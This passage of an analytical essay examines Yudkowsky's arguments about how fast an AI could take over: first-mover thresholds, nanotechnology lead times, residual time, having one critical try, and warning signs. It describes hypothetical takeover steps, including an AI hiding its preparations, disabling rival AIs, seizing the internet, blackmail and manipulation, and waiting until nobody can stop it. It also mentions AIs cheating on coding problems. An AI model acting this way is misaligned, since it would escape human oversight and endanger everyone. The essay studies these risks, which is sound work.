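Yudkowsky draws his most important practical conclusion from the short time to nanotechnology. In section 10 of his 2008 chapter, he sorts strategies for reducing risk by how many people have to cooperate. A unanimous strategy fails if even one person or small group refuses, so he considers it unworkable. A majoritarian strategy needs most of some large group, such as a country's voters, and can succeed if its supporters have decades to build a movement. A local strategy needs only a concentrated effort by enough talented people with enough money. He says raising $100 million is hard, but much easier than changing world politics.

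He thinks a majoritarian strategy for AI assumes that a majority of Friendly AIs, his term for AIs that reliably benefit people, can protect everyone from an unfriendly minority, and that the first AI can't cause a global catastrophe by itself. If both assumptions hold, researchers can copy whatever works, and laws that most of them obey may be enough.

He then argues that the first AI might well be able to cause such a catastrophe. Intelligence could jump sharply, and a sufficiently powerful AI might need only a short time to get nanotechnology or some other rapid infrastructure, so it could act before anyone had built a protective majority. He calls this a first-mover effect, in which the outcome depends mainly on the character of the first mind to pass a key threshold. An unfriendly mind can wipe out humanity, while a Friendly one can prevent hostile AIs from appearing or harming people,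 or find some other way to keep people safe. A local strategy is then possible in principle, because a single project has to succeed only once, though it must do so before anybody else builds an AI to a lower standard.

He gives three examples of such thresholds.

| Threshold | What the first AI does | What it must finish before a rival catches up |
|---|---|---|
| Self-sustaining improvement, where each improvement leads on average to more than one other | Becomes superintelligent within weeks | Becoming strong enough to overcome all opposition |
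| Rapid infrastructure | Gets nanotechnology six hours before its rival | Disabling the rival's research |
| Control of a unique resource | Absorbs the internet and keeps other AIs out | Taking over the computers |

In general, the AI's residual time must be shorter than its lead, so that it can stop its rivals before any of them passes the threshold. A shorter lead can be enough if the rivals have to go through the same slow steps. Suppose two AIs each need 100 days to build their infrastructure and one starts three days earlier. If neither interferes with the other in the meantime, it also finishes three days earlier. Only the final step of disabling the rival has to fit into those three days.

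In Yudkowsky's example of rapid infrastructure, the leading AI solves protein folding three days before its rival but gets nanotechnology only six hours before, so the rival has somehow made up 66 hours. Such a lead could be fragile, because one failed batch of proteins and a 72-hour reorder would have put the rival in front. An AI that needed fewer rounds of physical work could easily beat one that thought faster.

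The value of a six-hour lead also depends on how fast the new machinery doubles. If both sides start with the same amount and it doubles every hour, the leader will have 64 times as much as its rival. If it doubles once a day, the leader will have only 19% more. The doubling rate is a physical property of the machines, and faster thinking changes it only by finding a better design.

A much longer lead would make the first-mover effect possible without a very fast plan. *AGI Ruin* suggests that five other groups will be able to destroy the world within two years of the first group. In the example plan, a two-year lead is long enough for seven rounds of physical steps, while a six-month lead is long enough for only one. Finishing the original ten-year plan within two years implies a fraction of 0.8, while finishing it within three days implies 0.9992.

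Yudkowsky's own historical example is slower still. He calls humans a first mover because they got ahead of their closest relatives and ended up with all the technology. That took many thousands of years, but a first mover only has to be faster than its rivals, and no other species was close enough behind for the delay to matter.

If nanotechnology took ten years to build in full view, one of Yudkowsky's arguments for a local strategy would fail, because rivals would have time to catch up and governments to intervene. But he also relies on the other two thresholds, neither of which requires nanotechnology. An AI that kept its rivals off the internet could proceed slowly with the next steps, such as the economic domination, blackmail and manipulation he suggests.

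He gives a further reason for planning around a first mover even if none appears. He expects an AI designed to stay Friendly through a sudden jump in intelligence to stay Friendly through slow growth too, just as a bridge that can carry trucks can also carry cars. If no jump came, people could switch to a majoritarian strategy. This is a good reason to do the harder technical work, but a weaker reason to put off political work. He says a majoritarian strategy can take decades, so people who waited to see that progress was slow might start too late.

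### Having one chance and no warning

*AGI Ruin* argues that people must succeed at AI alignment, which means giving an AI aims that are safe for them, on the "first critical try". At some point, an AI will be capable of killing everyone, and if its aims are wrong, it will do so, leaving nobody to correct the mistake. Its makers can study weaker AIs first, which is safe only because those AIs can't kill everyone, but what they learn has to carry over to an AI that can.

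Yudkowsky's argument that humanity gets only one try doesn't depend on how long the killing takes. He treats the time limit as a separate difficulty, caused by the other groups that will soon be able to build equally dangerous AIs. He writes that either limit would threaten humanity even without the other. Refuting all his claims about speed would therefore not remove the problem of having only one try.

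*Irretrievability* illustrates the distinction with two space probes. Mars Observer had been flying for 330 days when NASA lost contact with it, three days before it was due to enter orbit. The most likely explanation is that fuel vapours had been leaking into its pipes for eleven months and exploded when the engine restarted. Viking 1 had worked on Mars for six years when engineers sent an update to protect its battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the probe's antenna, so they could never send another. One fault built up slowly and the other came late in a long mission, but neither probe could be recovered. Yudkowsky complains that people hear "one shot" as a claim that a superintelligence would win instantly.

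Another commenter on the essay uses the example of an asteroid heading for Earth to distinguish a limit on tries from a limit on time. If people can send a mission, watch it fail and send another, they are limited by time. If their only defence is a shield close to Earth, they can't find out whether it works until the asteroid arrives, so they have a single critical try even if they have a century to build it.

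Residual time does matter indirectly, because it affects which failures are fatal. If an AI needed 204 days of visible activity to take over, people might stop it on day 60 and learn a great deal from the attempt. Carlsmith argues more generally that people can learn from failures that fall short of catastrophe, including failed takeovers. With a longer residual time, more failures would fall short of catastrophe. But the extra time wouldn't help against an AI that waited until nobody could stop it, so the argument holds even if most of a takeover plan is slow physical work.

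Having one chance doesn't mean people will probably fail. Carlsmith notes that sipping from a new bottle of water is also a critical try, since the water could contain a deadly poison, but nobody worries because that is so unlikely. He adds that people sometimes succeed at complicated things the first time, such as the Moon landing, because they have practised in safer conditions that are similar enough. The dispute is mainly about whether weaker AIs are similar enough to dangerous ones. Christiano accuses Yudkowsky of moving from the claim that people must succeed on the first critical try to the claim that they can't learn anything beforehand. Yudkowsky's defenders reply that the question is whether people can learn enough. Measuring how long laboratories or factories take wouldn't answer that question.

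The claim that there would be no warning needs separate support. An AI could hide its preparations, or people could see the signs and misread them. *Will there be warning shots?*, on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, says that there are already plenty of warning signs, including AIs that cheat on coding problems, but that unmistakable ones are unlikely. This is weaker than the claim that there would be no warning at all, and more plausible. It depends on how people interpret the signs, which they could misread whether the plan took ten days or ten years.

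### Running events at the AI's pace

Yudkowsky's claim that events will happen on the AI's timescale once it has rapid infrastructure is the only one of the six that needs an accelerable fraction near one. Suppose "the AI's pace" means that events move at least half as fast as the AI thinks. Setting the compression in the formula to s/2 and solving for f gives

f = (s − 2) / (s − 1)

At a speed factor of 1,000, the fraction must be at least 0.999, which allows less than four days of waiting in a project that would take people ten years. At a million, it must be at least 0.999999, which allows about five minutes. The plan with 100 days of physical steps could run at most 36.5 times faster than people could carry it out, however fast the AI thought.

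Such high fractions are plausible for some work done entirely inside computers, such as proving theorems or searching software for flaws. They are much less plausible for building things, even with machinery far faster than any that exists today. In his review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson doubts that self-copying nanotechnology could consume the Earth's surface in "hours or days" without running into practical bottlenecks. Even if it could, an AI that thought a million times faster than a person would find the process very slow, like the hourly doublings discussed earlier. Aaronson is questioning whether the residual time could be so short, which matters more for people's safety than how slow the process seems to the AI.

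| Conclusion | What it requires | Fraction near one? | Short residual time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIs could win a conflict eventually | A workable plan that nobody stops | No | No |
| AIs could strike everyone at once | Hidden preparation and a coordinated final act | No | No |
| People would have no time to respond | Less time between discovery and completion than a response takes | No | Yes, unless the preparation stays hidden |
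| The first AI past a threshold decides the outcome | Stopping its rivals before they catch up | No | Yes, compared with its lead |
| There would be no warning and only one chance | Signs that people miss or misread, and a failure that nobody survives | No | No |
| Events after a threshold run at the AI's pace | Almost no waiting in anything the AI does | Yes | Yes, but a short time isn't enough if the work itself is short |
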